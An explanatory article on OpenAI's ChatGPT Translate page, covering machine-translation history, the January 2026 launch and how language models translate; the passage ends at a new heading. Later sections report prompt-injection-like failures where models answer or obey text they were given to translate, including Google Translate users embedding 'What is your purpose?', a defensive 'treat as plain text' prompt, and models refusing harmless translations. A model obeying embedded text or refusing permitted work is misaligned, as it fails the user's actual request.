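# ChatGPT Translate: OpenAI's Translation Tool and Its Rivalry with Google Translate

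## What is ChatGPT Translate, and how did machine translation work before it?

ChatGPT Translate is a free web page for translating text. OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, opened it in January 2026. The user types or pastes the source text (the text to translate) into one box and picks a target language, and the translation appears in a second box. Android Authority (2026) remarked that this would look very familiar to users of Google Translate. OpenAI states on the page that the tool supports about 50 languages, but SiliconANGLE, in *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026), put the number that worked at launch at 25.

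The page also offers four presets, which are ready-made requests for a different style. Tom's Guide listed them in *ChatGPT has a hidden translation tool*: one makes the translation more fluent, one makes it more business formal, one words it as if for a child, and one suits it to an academic audience. They mostly adjust register, the level of formality and the wording that suit a reader or situation. Each preset is a short prompt, meaning the instruction and text that a person gives to a language model. Choosing one takes the user into the ordinary ChatGPT, where they can go on to ask for a shorter version, the polite form or an explanation of a verb. In *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* (2026), Slator described this back-and-forth as the main difference from Google Translate and its German competitor DeepL, but added that professional translation platforms had offered control over tone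 for years.

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software, without a human translator. Its methods differ a good deal, and idioms show the differences well. An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its separate words. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, recall that idioms were used in 1952 as proof that machine translation was impossible, and that a 2019 guide for academics still recommended removing them from a text before machine translation. For example, "He survived by the skin of his teeth" means that he only just survived. A French speaker would say "Il a survécu de justesse," which doesn't mention teeth.

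### Statistical translation and the start of Google Translate

The older commercial systems followed rules. Linguists wrote vocabularies and grammars by hand for each language, which took a lot of work. Starting in 2001, Google used commercial software to offer translation between English and eight other languages. Google wrote in *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) that the quality "wasn't very good" and barely improved over the next few years.

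Its replacement learned from examples. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, described feeding the computer billions of words of text, some paired with human translations and some written only in the target language. The software uses the paired texts to estimate which words and phrases correspond, and the target-language text to learn which sequences of words look natural. The usual version, phrase-based translation, cuts a sentence into short pieces, looks up candidate translations for each piece in an enormous table, and chooses the combination with the best overall score.

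These tables were very large. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) describes a phrase-based system for English and French, built from about 12 million sentence pairs, whose table had 516 million entries. Phrases in the table could be up to seven words long, so the six-word idiom about the teeth would fit. If human translators had rendered it as "de justesse" often enough in the training texts, a system of this kind could copy that translation. Otherwise, it would fall back on entries for smaller pieces of the idiom and translate "skin" and "teeth" literally.

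The method was best at copying, and many of its errors came from cutting sentences into pieces. In the French translation of "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us," the verb has to agree with the plural "calls," not the nearer noun "mother." A system that handles the pieces largely independently tends to get this wrong. Isabelle and colleagues wrote three test sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, and their phrase-based system got the agreement wrong in all three. Och warned users in 2006 that news translated better than novels and that they should probably not try poetry.

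An early version at Google was also slow, needing 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later, engineers had cut the time to under a second per sentence. Google Translate launched as a statistical service in April 2006, and Chinese and Arabic were the first languages on the new system. By 2012 it covered 64 languages, including Basque, Swahili and others with what Google called "a small web presence." These are usually called low-resource languages because there is little digital text in them for a machine to learn from. Every method since 2006 has also depended on data and had difficulty with these languages.

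### Neural translation and DeepL

Neural machine translation replaces the phrase table with a single neural network, which learns from pairs of translated sentences and handles each sentence as a whole. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) describes Google's version. An encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into a list of vectors (strings of numbers), each of which represents the meaning of the words read so far. A decoder then writes the translation one word at a time, giving more weight at each step to the vectors that matter most for the next word, a technique known as attention. Because the decoder can draw on the whole sentence, it can match a verb to its subject.

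Google switched its Chinese-to-English translation, which handled about 18 million translations a day, to the new system in September 2016. In November it did the same for translation between English and eight other languages, including French, German, Japanese and Turkish. These eight language pairs accounted for more than 35% of Google Translate requests. Google's *Found in translation* called the change a bigger improvement than those of the previous ten years combined.

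Google was describing its own product, but it had measurements to support its claims. Bilingual people compared translations side by side, and the technical paper, *Google’s Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reported 60% fewer errors on average than with the phrase-based system. That comparison used simple, isolated sentences. Isabelle and colleagues, who worked at Canada's National Research Council and, in Foster's case, at Google, designed a harder test. They wrote 108 short English sentences, each built around one point where French works differently, and asked three bilingual judges whether the translation handled that point correctly. Their phrase-based system succeeded 31% of the time, a neural system trained on the same data 53%, and Google's neural system, which had far more data and a much bigger network, 68%. Two months earlier, Google's old system had got only 4 of 35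 right on a shorter version of the test. The gain was therefore real even on sentences that experts had chosen to be difficult, although the best system still failed on nearly a third of them. Le and Schuster themselves listed errors that no human translator would make, such as dropped words and garbled names, and pointed out that the system translated each sentence without regard to the paragraph around it.

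DeepL, a company based in Cologne, launched its translator in August 2017. The translator came from the founders of Linguee, an online dictionary started in 2009. In an interview with Slator soon after the launch, DeepL's chief technology officer agreed that it had been "a very confident launch" for a German firm taking on American ones. That confidence rested largely on the human translations Linguee had spent years collecting, which insideHPC's *German Tech Company DeepL Launches DeepL Translator* (2017) puts at over a billion texts. DeepL began with English and six other European languages, while Google Translate supported 103 languages at the time. All seven had plenty of good translations to learn from, so they were a sensible choice for a company that wanted to compete on quality.

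Neural systems were at first worse than phrase-based ones at translating idioms. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He survived by the skin of his teeth," which a neural system translated as "Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents." This is grammatical but meaningless in French. Isabelle and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern. Of six common idioms, their phrase-based system translated three acceptably, a neural system trained on the same data translated none, and Google's neural system translated two. Six idioms are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but this was the only area where they saw a clear advantage for the phrase-based system. They offered the plausible explanation that neural systems were good at learning general patterns but poor at memorization, which idioms require. Five years later, *Automatic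 Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler, 2022) still described idioms as a major open problem, with systems tending to translate them word by word.

Raunak and colleagues at Microsoft suspect that the training material is part of the cause. Translated sentences from the web are often very literal, and some are undetected output from earlier translation software. Even good human translations read a little differently from text originally written in the language, so a network trained only on translations will produce text that reads like a translation.

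Baziotis and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained some of their networks on ordinary text in one language at a time before showing them any translations. These networks handled idioms substantially better, even when the translation examples contained none of the idioms in the test. They also responded to the words around an idiom, which the networks trained only on translations largely ignored.

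### Language models that translate on request

A large language model takes that preparation much further. It is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It doesn't need specific training on pairs of sentences, although text from the web inevitably includes some translations. Users ask for a translation in the prompt, just as they might ask for a summary. When Raunak and colleagues gave the sentence about the teeth to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, it produced "Il a survécu de justesse."

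They then tested the difference on 100 sentences in each of six directions, between English and German, Chinese and Russian. Bilingual annotators decided which of two translations was more literal, one from Microsoft's neural system and one from a later GPT-3 model. They chose Microsoft's more often in all six directions, by 52 to 32 with 16 ties from English into German, but only 42 to 38 from Chinese into English. Only one person judged each direction, so the narrow results could easily have gone the other way, but the wide ones are harder to dismiss.

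A less literal translation is not necessarily better, as Raunak and colleagues noted, because a system may depart from the wording either to convey a phrase's meaning or because it has misread the phrase. They therefore compared German translations of English sentences containing idioms, names or plain descriptive phrases. An automatic quality score put the GPT model 5.9 points ahead of Microsoft's system on idioms, but 1.5 points behind on names and about 2.5 behind on descriptions. The early language model was therefore better only on idioms, where literal translation fails.

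That result may overstate the GPT model's lead, because the model wrote the test sentences itself, which may have made them easier for it to translate. But automatic scores are unreliable for idioms, which could have made the lead look smaller than it was. Marmonier and colleagues collected English sentences with both a literal and an idiomatic translation, in nine languages, and found that most scoring systems, especially older ones, scored the literal version higher. They interpret the research since then as showing that language models have steadily improved at translating idioms.

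Language models can also make the opposite mistake to the older neural systems and read a literal phrase as an idiom. Someone can get cold feet from nerves before a wedding or from an hour in the snow, and only the first is an idiom. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), native speakers and language models answered the same multiple-choice questions about what such phrases meant in context. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, was right 95% of the time when the phrase was figurative, close to the native speakers' 97%. When the phrase was literal, the model's accuracy fell to 59%, while the speakers' fell only to 89%. The test involved no translation, but a model that misreads the source text is unlikely to translate it well.

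None of these experiments used ChatGPT Translate, but they show that OpenAI's models could translate on request well before the page existed. ChatGPT could do so from its release in November 2022. Anyone could paste in a paragraph, ask for it in Portuguese, and then ask for a politer version. The page that opened in January 2026 made this ability easier to find and quicker to use. By then, OpenAI's competitors were also using language models for translation. DeepL had introduced its own language model in 2024, and Yao (2026) wrote in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that Google now uses its Gemini models in the service, which began with phrase tables.

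## What did OpenAI release in January 2026, and why as a separate page?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Translate without an announcement, so the earliest accounts come from reporters who came across the page. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Translate is here to take on Google Translate* (2026) appeared at 10:59 p.m. Eastern time on January 14, and PhoneArena's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate* credits Android Authority with spotting the tool first. But Rocky, a writer in Taiwan, may have been earlier. Rocky's *ChatGPT Translate is a web-based AI translation tool developed by OpenAI* (2026) describes the same page and is also dated January 14. It was almost noon on January 15 in Taiwan when Android Authority published, so if the post's date is in local time, Rocky was ahead by about half a day or more.

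Most of the coverage followed on January 15. SiliconANGLE and Slator gave that day as the launch date, although Android Authority had described the page the evening before. SiliconANGLE, Slator and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate, a standalone tool* all pointed out that OpenAI had announced nothing. According to Thurrott, a technology news site, OpenAI was hardly promoting the tool inside ChatGPT either, so most people would have had to find it through a news story or a web search.

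The page may have been online even longer. Particle.news' *OpenAI Quietly Launches ChatGPT Translate as a Standalone Web Tool*, a summary of other outlets' stories, mentions reporters who had noticed it in earlier snapshots at the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. The summary doesn't date the snapshots or name the reporters, and Android Authority, SiliconANGLE and Slator don't mention any snapshots. Even a genuine snapshot might not show whether the translation box worked yet. The tool was certainly open to the public by January 14.

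OpenAI spoke about it publicly two weeks later. LatestLY's *ChatGPT Translate Interface Launched by OpenAI, Supports 47 Languages* (2026) dates the announcement to January 29, citing OpenAI's X account. The article came out on the morning of January 30 in India, when it was still January 29 in the eastern United States, so the date is plausible. Only the number of languages was new, though LatestLY called the news a major upgrade. The web address and the four styles it described had been there since mid-January. The Mainstream's *OpenAI officially unveils ChatGPT Translate to boost language access and localisation* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT had always been great at languages and added, "ChatGPT Translate highlights this capability, which we're working to make even better."

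OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list changes to ChatGPT, but no entry up to October 30 covers the launch, alteration or withdrawal of ChatGPT Translate. The January 15 entry is about finding details in past chats, and the January 29 entry is about the retirement of GPT-4o, an older model. The notes do include minor changes, such as a Snake game, announced in September, that some users would see while they waited for a picture. They also include other pages with their own addresses, such as one for images in December 2025 and one for the football World Cup in June 2026.

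### How many languages?

OpenAI and reporters gave at least six different figures for the number of languages, partly because they were counting different things. TechSpot, for example, counted the menu entries, while OpenAI didn't explain on the page what its figure covered.

| Number | When | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Launch | OpenAI, on the page | Not explained |
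| A little over 20 | Launch | Rocky | Target languages in the menu |
| 25 | January 15 | SiliconANGLE | Languages that worked |
| 28 | Launch | TechSpot | Menu entries, including regional variants |
| 47 | January 29 | OpenAI, as reported by LatestLY | Languages the tool supports |
| More than 40 | Late January | OpenAI, as quoted by The Mainstream | Languages ChatGPT can translate |

The reporters' own language counts are close, and regional variants could explain some of the difference. TechSpot counted Brazilian and European Portuguese separately in its total of 28, so a reporter who treated such pairs as one language would get a lower number. OpenAI may also have been adding languages during those days.

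The gap between that figure and "more than 50" is harder to explain. Rocky guessed that the higher figure referred to source languages, since the tool could detect the language of pasted text. Slator's first tests give this some support. The tool handled some languages that weren't in the interface, though Slator doesn't say which ones, or whether it was translating from them or into them. A language model can attempt any language that appeared in its training text, so the length of the menu reflects what OpenAI chose to offer more than what the model could do.

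The figure of 47 from January 29 is OpenAI's most precise. If the menu grew from 28 entries to 47, OpenAI added 19 in about two weeks, but neither LatestLY nor The Mainstream lists the new ones. The "40+" in the company's statement refers to ChatGPT as a whole and is compatible with 47. Oddly, OpenAI's exact count at the end of the month was lower than the "more than 50" it had put on the page earlier that month.

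LatestLY describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT Translate turned "47 languages and counting" into the Portuguese "47 idiomas e contando," and took it as a sign that the tool handles nuance better than Google Translate, but a word-for-word translation of four words can't show that. The Mainstream connected the launch with IndQA, OpenAI's test of how AI systems perform across Indian languages and cultures. OpenAI mentioned IndQA, but as one way of making its technology more useful in general, and the article gives no IndQA result for the translator.

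### What the page promised and what worked

OpenAI's text on the page described more features than people could use. TechRound reported that OpenAI presented the service as a fast way to translate text, voice or images, such as casual messages, emails, book excerpts, menus, screenshots and signs. According to SiliconANGLE, the text also mentioned uploaded files, business documents that would keep the style of the original, and help for students learning a language. Slator noted that OpenAI also recommended the tool for situations where politeness or safety depended on clear wording.

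On a desktop computer, visitors could translate only plain text, but they didn't need an account. TechSpot reported that short passages usually took less than five seconds, noticeably less than the same request in ordinary ChatGPT. Android Authority found a microphone in the browser version on a phone, so users could speak the source text. Users could not add images or documents, and there was no mode for a live conversation between two people. Slator found no app. It also found no working voice input, perhaps because its staff tried the page on a desktop.

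OpenAI already had the technology for most of the features the new page lacked. Neowin's *New ChatGPT Translate tool focuses on tone and context challenges Google Translate* pointed out that the full ChatGPT could listen to one language and answer aloud in another. It could also translate a photo of a menu or a street sign and answer questions about it. A traveler who opened the new page in January to read a sign would have had to switch to the chatbot.

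Even plain text didn't always work. The Decoder ran into apparent length limits and sometimes got a chatbot's request for clarification instead of a translation, with no way to reply. PhoneArena wrote that the tool often failed and called it "painfully undercooked." Reporters at both outlets found the page unfinished, though they were describing impressions from the first days, not measured failure rates.

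The English version of Rocky's post contains a similar failure. In its list of the four presets, a request for "the Traditional Chinese text you would like translated into formal business English" appears in place of the business preset. The translation software evidently treated the preset as an instruction instead of translating it. Rocky doesn't name the software, so this isn't evidence about ChatGPT Translate, but it does show how a language model can follow text that it should translate.

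TechSpot expected a more official rollout within weeks, and SiliconANGLE thought OpenAI might relaunch the tool with more features. The January 29 announcement confirmed TechSpot's prediction. It is doubtful that the tool had gained features by then, because neither LatestLY nor The Mainstream mentions that it could handle images or documents.

### Does the page still exist?

It is uncertain whether the two-box page still works in late 2026. On September 16, the menu on the front page of *ChatGPT* gave logged-out visitors links to images and plugins, and listed the research feature, but had no link to a translator. That doesn't show the page is gone, because OpenAI also did little to promote the tool inside ChatGPT in January, when the page certainly worked.

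The release notes don't show whether the page still exists. During 2026 OpenAI used them to announce the end of its Atlas browser and of an older image tool, the DALL·E GPT, each about a month ahead. It gave no such notice for ChatGPT Translate, but this is only weak evidence that the page still exists, because OpenAI never listed its launch and might not list its removal. Rocky's post is marked as updated on August 4, but it still describes a menu of little more than 20 languages, so whoever updated it probably didn't try the tool again.

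If the page still works, it probably runs on a different model. Rocky guessed that the tool used GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time, though OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT on June 12. The translations that reporters tried in January may therefore be a poor guide to what a visitor would get now.

OpenAI put the language features it did announce during the year into ordinary ChatGPT. In June it added written and spoken help with pronunciation in more than 60 languages, along with a better speech-to-text model for dictation. In September it added flashcards, which a student could use for vocabulary. One might have expected some of these features on the January page, since OpenAI had advertised it to language learners.

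### Why a separate page?

OpenAI hasn't fully explained why it made a separate page for translation when ChatGPT could already translate. The suggested reasons are inferences, mostly from how the page looked and what it could do.

SiliconANGLE suggested that the page was a prototype, citing the lack of an announcement, the short menu and the unfinished upload feature. It also pointed to SearchGPT, a search engine that OpenAI launched in July 2024 to collect feedback and built into ChatGPT a few months later. The page's unfinished state fits that comparison, but OpenAI had less to test this time. ChatGPT had been translating since 2022, so a prototype could mainly have tested whether people wanted a simpler screen. The Mainstream took OpenAI's promise of improvements as a sign that the tool was more than a short experiment, but a company could make the same promise about an experiment that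 it hoped would succeed.

The Decoder saw the tool mainly as a gateway to the chatbot, because the presets led there. The design supports this reading. Anyone could get a plain translation without an account, but asking for a more formal version opened a chat, where OpenAI could offer an account and eventually a subscription. Neowin found the jump clunky and wanted the restyled text to appear on the page itself. A company interested only in translation would presumably have built it that way.

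OpenAI also had a new reason to want more people in the chatbot. According to its release notes, it began testing advertisements there on February 9 for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. The timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI may also have sent people to the existing chat because that took less work than building a second editor.

A separate page can also turn up when someone searches the web for a translator. Regular ChatGPT users could already ask the chatbot to translate, so the people OpenAI stood to gain were those who type "translate" into a search engine and use whatever appears. The page's text about emails, menus and street signs would help a search engine match it to what they want. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI advertised for a content strategist with experience in search engine optimization (getting pages to rank highly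 in search results) at $310,000 to $393,000, and later advertised a second job with a similar focus. The code behind ChatGPT's front page also contains a list of keywords with misspellings such as "chat gbt" and "chap gpt."

This evidence shows that OpenAI wanted visitors from search engines, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built the translator to attract them. That motive would explain why the release notes don't mention the translator, since existing users had little need to hear about a page for newcomers. But OpenAI might also have left it out because it was a prototype. Figures for how many people reached the translator through a search engine would be much better evidence.

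Slator saw the launch as part of a wider move in language AI from general models to single-purpose products. OpenAI's other releases at the time fit that pattern. On January 7, a week before reporters found the translator, OpenAI began rolling out Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for questions about health and wellness. It had introduced a shopping tool in November and a page for images in December, and a personal finance section followed in May. The idea that ChatGPT Translate came from the same plan is an inference.

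Health also had a practical reason to be separate. Users could connect their medical records to it, and OpenAI kept the conversations apart from other chats and didn't use them to train its main models. The translator added little to the chatbot beyond speed and a simpler screen, so it was closer to the World Cup page, which gave people with a particular interest a place to start using ChatGPT.

People were already using ChatGPT to translate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic. Translation made up 4.5% of them, slightly more than computer programming at 4.2% and less than health, fitness and self-care at 5.7%. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by the summer of 2025, so at that share more than 100 million a day would have been about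 translation. The sample covered consumer accounts and ended half a year before the ChatGPT Translate page opened, so it doesn't show how many of these people later used the page.

That figure helps explain why OpenAI would release a translation product, but not why it needed a separate page, since all those people had managed without one. OpenAI's remark that the tool "highlights this capability" comes closest to an official reason. It suggests that the page was meant to show people something ChatGPT could already do, which fits a gateway or a page for newcomers better than a prototype. OpenAI may well have had several of these motives, though any one could have been enough because the page appears to have been cheap to make.

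## How does the tool turn a text into a translation?

Suppose a visitor wants to translate "The crane is blocking the path" into Spanish. They type it into the left-hand box, and the page detects that it is in English, unless they have already chosen the language from the menu. OpenAI hasn't explained how the detection works. A small separate program could do it, or the language model could do it while translating. A full sentence gives either one enough text to identify the language, but a single word such as "chat" could be English or French, so it is worth choosing the language from the menu for very short texts.

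The page translates as the visitor types, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly launched a Google Translate rival*. It must therefore send the text to the model more than once, probably whenever the visitor pauses. Someone who pauses after "The crane" may see the translation change when they finish the sentence.

The tool sends the model a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the source text. OpenAI hasn't published its system prompt, but researchers' prompts for the same job are short. The one in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) describes the model as an expert translator, names the target language and instructs it to return only the translation. Without that last instruction, a chatbot might add an introduction or a list of alternatives. The model's reply appears in the right-hand box, where the visitor can copy it with a button.

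If the visitor now chooses the "Business formal" preset, the page opens ordinary ChatGPT with the matching request already filled in, according to Neowin. The visitor can then add more information. For example, if the Spanish has the wrong kind of crane, they can type "I meant the bird" and ask for a new version. None of the launch reports mentions a place to type such a correction on the two-box page.

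The chat may also run on a different model from the translation page, so a user could get the first translation from one model and the restyled version from another. OpenAI began moving ordinary ChatGPT to GPT-6 on October 7, 2026, with a version called Sol for most paid plans and one called Luna for the Free and Go plans. The release note for that change doesn't mention the translation page.

### How a language model chooses each word

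A language model writes a translation one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | x, i) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x, i)

Here x is the source text, i is the instruction and y is the translation. The token at position t is y_t, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. The vertical bar means "given," and ∏ means the probabilities for all positions are multiplied together.

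The crane sentence shows what the instruction adds. Spanish has two words for "crane," "grúa" for the machine and "grulla" for the bird. Both are feminine, so the translation can begin with "La" either way. Suppose the model gives "La" a probability of 0.9 and then, given "La," gives "grúa" 0.8 and "grulla" 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and a real model might split either word into several tokens.) The opening "La grúa" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "La grulla" has 0.09. The English sentence could mean the bird, but a machine is more likely to block a path.

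Adding "This is for a sign in a nature reserve" to the instruction, i, might change the probabilities after "La" to 0.1 for "grúa" and 0.85 for "grulla," even though the source text and target language stay the same. The bird would then be the more likely translation.

Each chosen token becomes part of y_<t for every later step. A model that writes its answer directly can't go back and change a word, so after "La grúa" the rest of the sentence will be about a machine. The software also usually picks tokens with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one. That may explain the warning in Make Tech Easier's *New ChatGPT Translate Brings Smarter Translations* that running the same text again can give inconsistent results.

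A dedicated neural machine translation system also writes one token at a time, but its probabilities, p(y_t | y_<t, x), depend only on the source text x and the tokens already written. Its developers may add a few fixed settings, such as formal or informal address, but a user can supply other context, such as the nature reserve, only in the source text, for example by adding "Please do not feed it." Even that would not have helped with Google's 2016 neural system, which translated each sentence separately. The extra sentence should help on OpenAI's page, where a visitor could add it on the left and delete its translation afterward.

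A model can use the words around an ambiguous one to translate it, as shown by an example from Victoria Livingstone, a former translation checker quoted by languagehat in *More on AI Translation* (2025). A client once sent her office a Spanish document in which Google Translate had turned "HIP's asthma program" into a phrase about asthma of the hip. HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. When Livingstone gave the phrase to ChatGPT in 2025, it kept HIP as a name, even without the rest of the brochure. The capital letters and the word "program" were probably enough. Google's mistake was years old by then, so the example isn't a fair comparison of the two companies.

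Livingstone also tried a line from a public notice, "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies." ChatGPT translated it literally. Years earlier, Livingstone's Mexican colleague had found the literal version bizarre, because the rubber duck is a familiar symbol in the United States but not in Mexico, so the two had probably settled on the Spanish word for "toys." They knew who would see the notice, but ChatGPT couldn't get that from the sentence, and Livingstone doesn't mention including it in the prompt.

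### Which model does the page use?

Developer Sash Zats reported that the page used GPT-5 with a visible system prompt for a translation assistant. This is the most direct account of how the page worked, but it is one person's observation, and OpenAI had not confirmed which model the tool used when Slator covered the launch. The Decoder sometimes got chatbot replies from the tool and similarly concluded from them that it was essentially a prompt in a new interface, not a specialized translation model.

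Even a visible system prompt may not contain all of the model's instructions. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that he asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's developer interface, and it answered correctly although he hadn't supplied the date. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was apparently adding its own text even when a developer supplied a system prompt. If the translation page reached the model in the same way, the full prompt may have contained more than Zats could see.

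The name GPT-5 also doesn't specify the exact version. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast version for everyday use, is a natural guess. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about five weeks before reporters found the translation page, and *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists translation among Instant's clear improvements. But OpenAI gave no translation score to support that claim, and it offered the new models to paying users first, while the translation page was free to everyone.

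The page is faster than ordinary ChatGPT, and TechSpot reported speculation that OpenAI was using a dedicated or heavily optimized system for translation. A simpler explanation is that the page produces fewer tokens, each of which takes time. Ordinary ChatGPT often adds an introduction, some alternatives or a stretch of reasoning before the answer. A general model asked for the translation alone, with little or no reasoning, would be faster without any special engineering. OpenAI already gave developers a setting that turned off the reasoning in GPT-5.2 Thinking, and recommended it for uses where delays matter.

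TechSpot didn't report how many passages the early testers timed or how long the passages were, so the comparison can't settle the question of speed. Make Tech Easier, however, considered the tool slow for quick lookups and large blocks of text. Both accounts could be right if Make Tech Easier was comparing it with conventional translators, which don't need a large general-purpose model.

### Why does it sometimes answer instead of translating?

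The instruction and the source text reach a language model as one stream of tokens. A prompt can label the two parts, but the labels are also just tokens. Nothing in the formula forces the model to treat i as an instruction and x as text to translate. If the source text looks like a question, the most probable next token may begin an answer rather than a translation.

PhoneArena's reporter ran into this in January after pasting in the title of one of their own recent articles and asking for Spanish. The tool returned "something like an answer to a question." It translated some other phrases, but several more attempts failed the same way. PhoneArena doesn't give the title, or the number of attempts needed to calculate a failure rate. The requests for clarification that The Decoder received probably have the same cause, since chatbots often ask what the user wants when they get a fragment of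 text with no obvious purpose.

A dedicated neural system is much less likely to fail in this way, because it has learned only from translations, never from answering questions. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites research on 100 translation directions in which language models made different kinds of errors from conventional systems. It lists these errors as output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, call one group of such failures instruction detachment, which Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* explains as translating into the wrong language or not translating at all.

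Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, measured how often this happens when the source text is a question or a request. They asked six models, three of them from OpenAI, to translate such texts into languages including Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. They labeled the instruction and the input separately in each prompt. GPT-4o then judged the results by checking, for example, whether the text was now in French and whether it still had all its multiple-choice options. The table gives the share of the 100 texts of each kind that each OpenAI model translated properly.

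| Text to translate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problem | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| Request for computer code | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Reasoning question with multiple-choice answers | 40% | 72% | 72% |
| Short scene with a multiple-choice question about the people in it | 8% | 47% | 26% |
| Plot summary followed by a question | 41% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, was nearly perfect on math problems but translated only 7 of the 100 plot summaries. Hwang and colleagues checked the failures on summaries by hand, across all their tasks, and found that most were attempts to answer the question. The output lengths support this, since the summaries ran to hundreds of tokens but most outputs had fewer than 200. GPT-3.5, which is older and generally weaker, did much better on these texts, so a more capable model is not necessarily a safer choice here.

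Longer passages made the problem worse. GPT-4o translated 31% properly when the summaries were about 360 tokens long, but only 2% when they were about 3,000 tokens long. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model follows the instruction less reliably when the question is further from it. A long email that ends with a question is structured similarly, although the sender's question is usually part of a conversation rather than a reading test.

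Hwang and colleagues chose all these texts because they were likely to mislead a model. A menu or a weather report contains little for a model to answer, so the failure rate in everyday use should be far lower. The OpenAI models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't be assumed to apply to GPT-5 or GPT-6. PhoneArena's experience suggests only that whatever model the page used in January 2026 still had the problem.

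OpenAI could reduce the problem by improving its system prompt, but probably couldn't remove it that way. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that puts markers around the source text and tells the model to treat it strictly as plain text and not to follow any instructions inside it. Hwang and colleagues tried a similar sentence with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Its success rate rose from 70% to 75% on reasoning questions and from 92% to 96% on math problems, but still reached only 13% on the plot summaries. Changing the order of the prompt had a larger effect. When the instruction came after the source text, the success rate on requests for code fell from 82% to 8%.

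Requests for a change of style failed even more often. Across all six models and all five kinds of text, the average success rate was 30% for restyling and 53% for translation. The presets in ChatGPT Translate ask for a change of style, so the same fault could occur in the chat, though the user can reply there and repeat the request.

### What happens inside the model

In *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), Wu, Liu and several of the same colleagues later looked for the cause inside Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They broke the model's internal activity down into thousands of features, patterns that become active only for some inputs. They kept the features that were active in at least 60% of translation requests, then narrowed these to 45 that pushed the model's activity in a consistent direction.

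When the researchers turned off such features in a late layer of the network, the share of unfaithful output rose by 48 percentage points. They counted text in an unexpected language, empty replies and repetitions of the source text as unfaithful. Strengthening a single feature cut the unfaithful share from 19% to 10% in English-to-Chinese translation and from 42% to 29% in English-to-Arabic.

The strengthened features also made the model more likely to begin with a phrase such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share of outputs with such an opening rose from 46% to 77%. The formula shows why this would help. Once "Translation:" is part of y_<t, a translation is by far the most likely continuation. If the output instead begins as an answer to the text, the rest of the answer is likely to follow.

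Extra training worked even better. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on 20,000 English-to-Chinese sentence pairs, chosen from good translations for which the features had been weakly active, the share of unfaithful output fell from 19% to 0.9%. Even 20,000 pairs chosen at random reduced it to 3.6%. A model with special training in translation might therefore have failed less often than OpenAI's page did in January, which gives some support to The Decoder's view of the tool. That support is limited because the tests used general translation material, not texts designed to provoke an answer. The selection method also had no clear advantage when the researchers used Gemma's features to choose training data for a Llama model, so the details may not apply to OpenAI's much larger models.

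### Refusals, and the same fault in Google Translate

A chatbot can also refuse to translate. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) describes tests on social media posts in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused up to 3% of requests as offensive or harmful. When the prompt included detailed guidelines, refusals rose to as much as 8%, probably because the guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity. The model also failed on texts that were very short or seemed incomplete, such as a lone hashtag. That resembles the trouble with PhoneArena's headline, also a short text without context.

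OpenAI's models may behave differently. Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to help fully or to refuse outright. With GPT-5, it shifted its focus to whether the answer itself is safe. A faithful translation of an insult would often pass that test. Still, in December 2025 the company listed excessive refusals among the known ChatGPT problems it was working on. None of the reporters who tried the translation page in January mentions a refusal.

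Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, users got Google Translate to answer questions instead of translating them. In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* reported that users who added "What is your purpose?" in the target language to a text for translation received a reply about the service itself. This happened only in the new Advanced mode, which appears to use a language model that follows instructions, and only for some languages. Users could avoid it by switching back to the Classic mode. The launch reports on ChatGPT Translate describe no such alternative, so a visitor who got an answer there could only reword the text or move to the chat.

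## What do the style options change, and can they alter the meaning?
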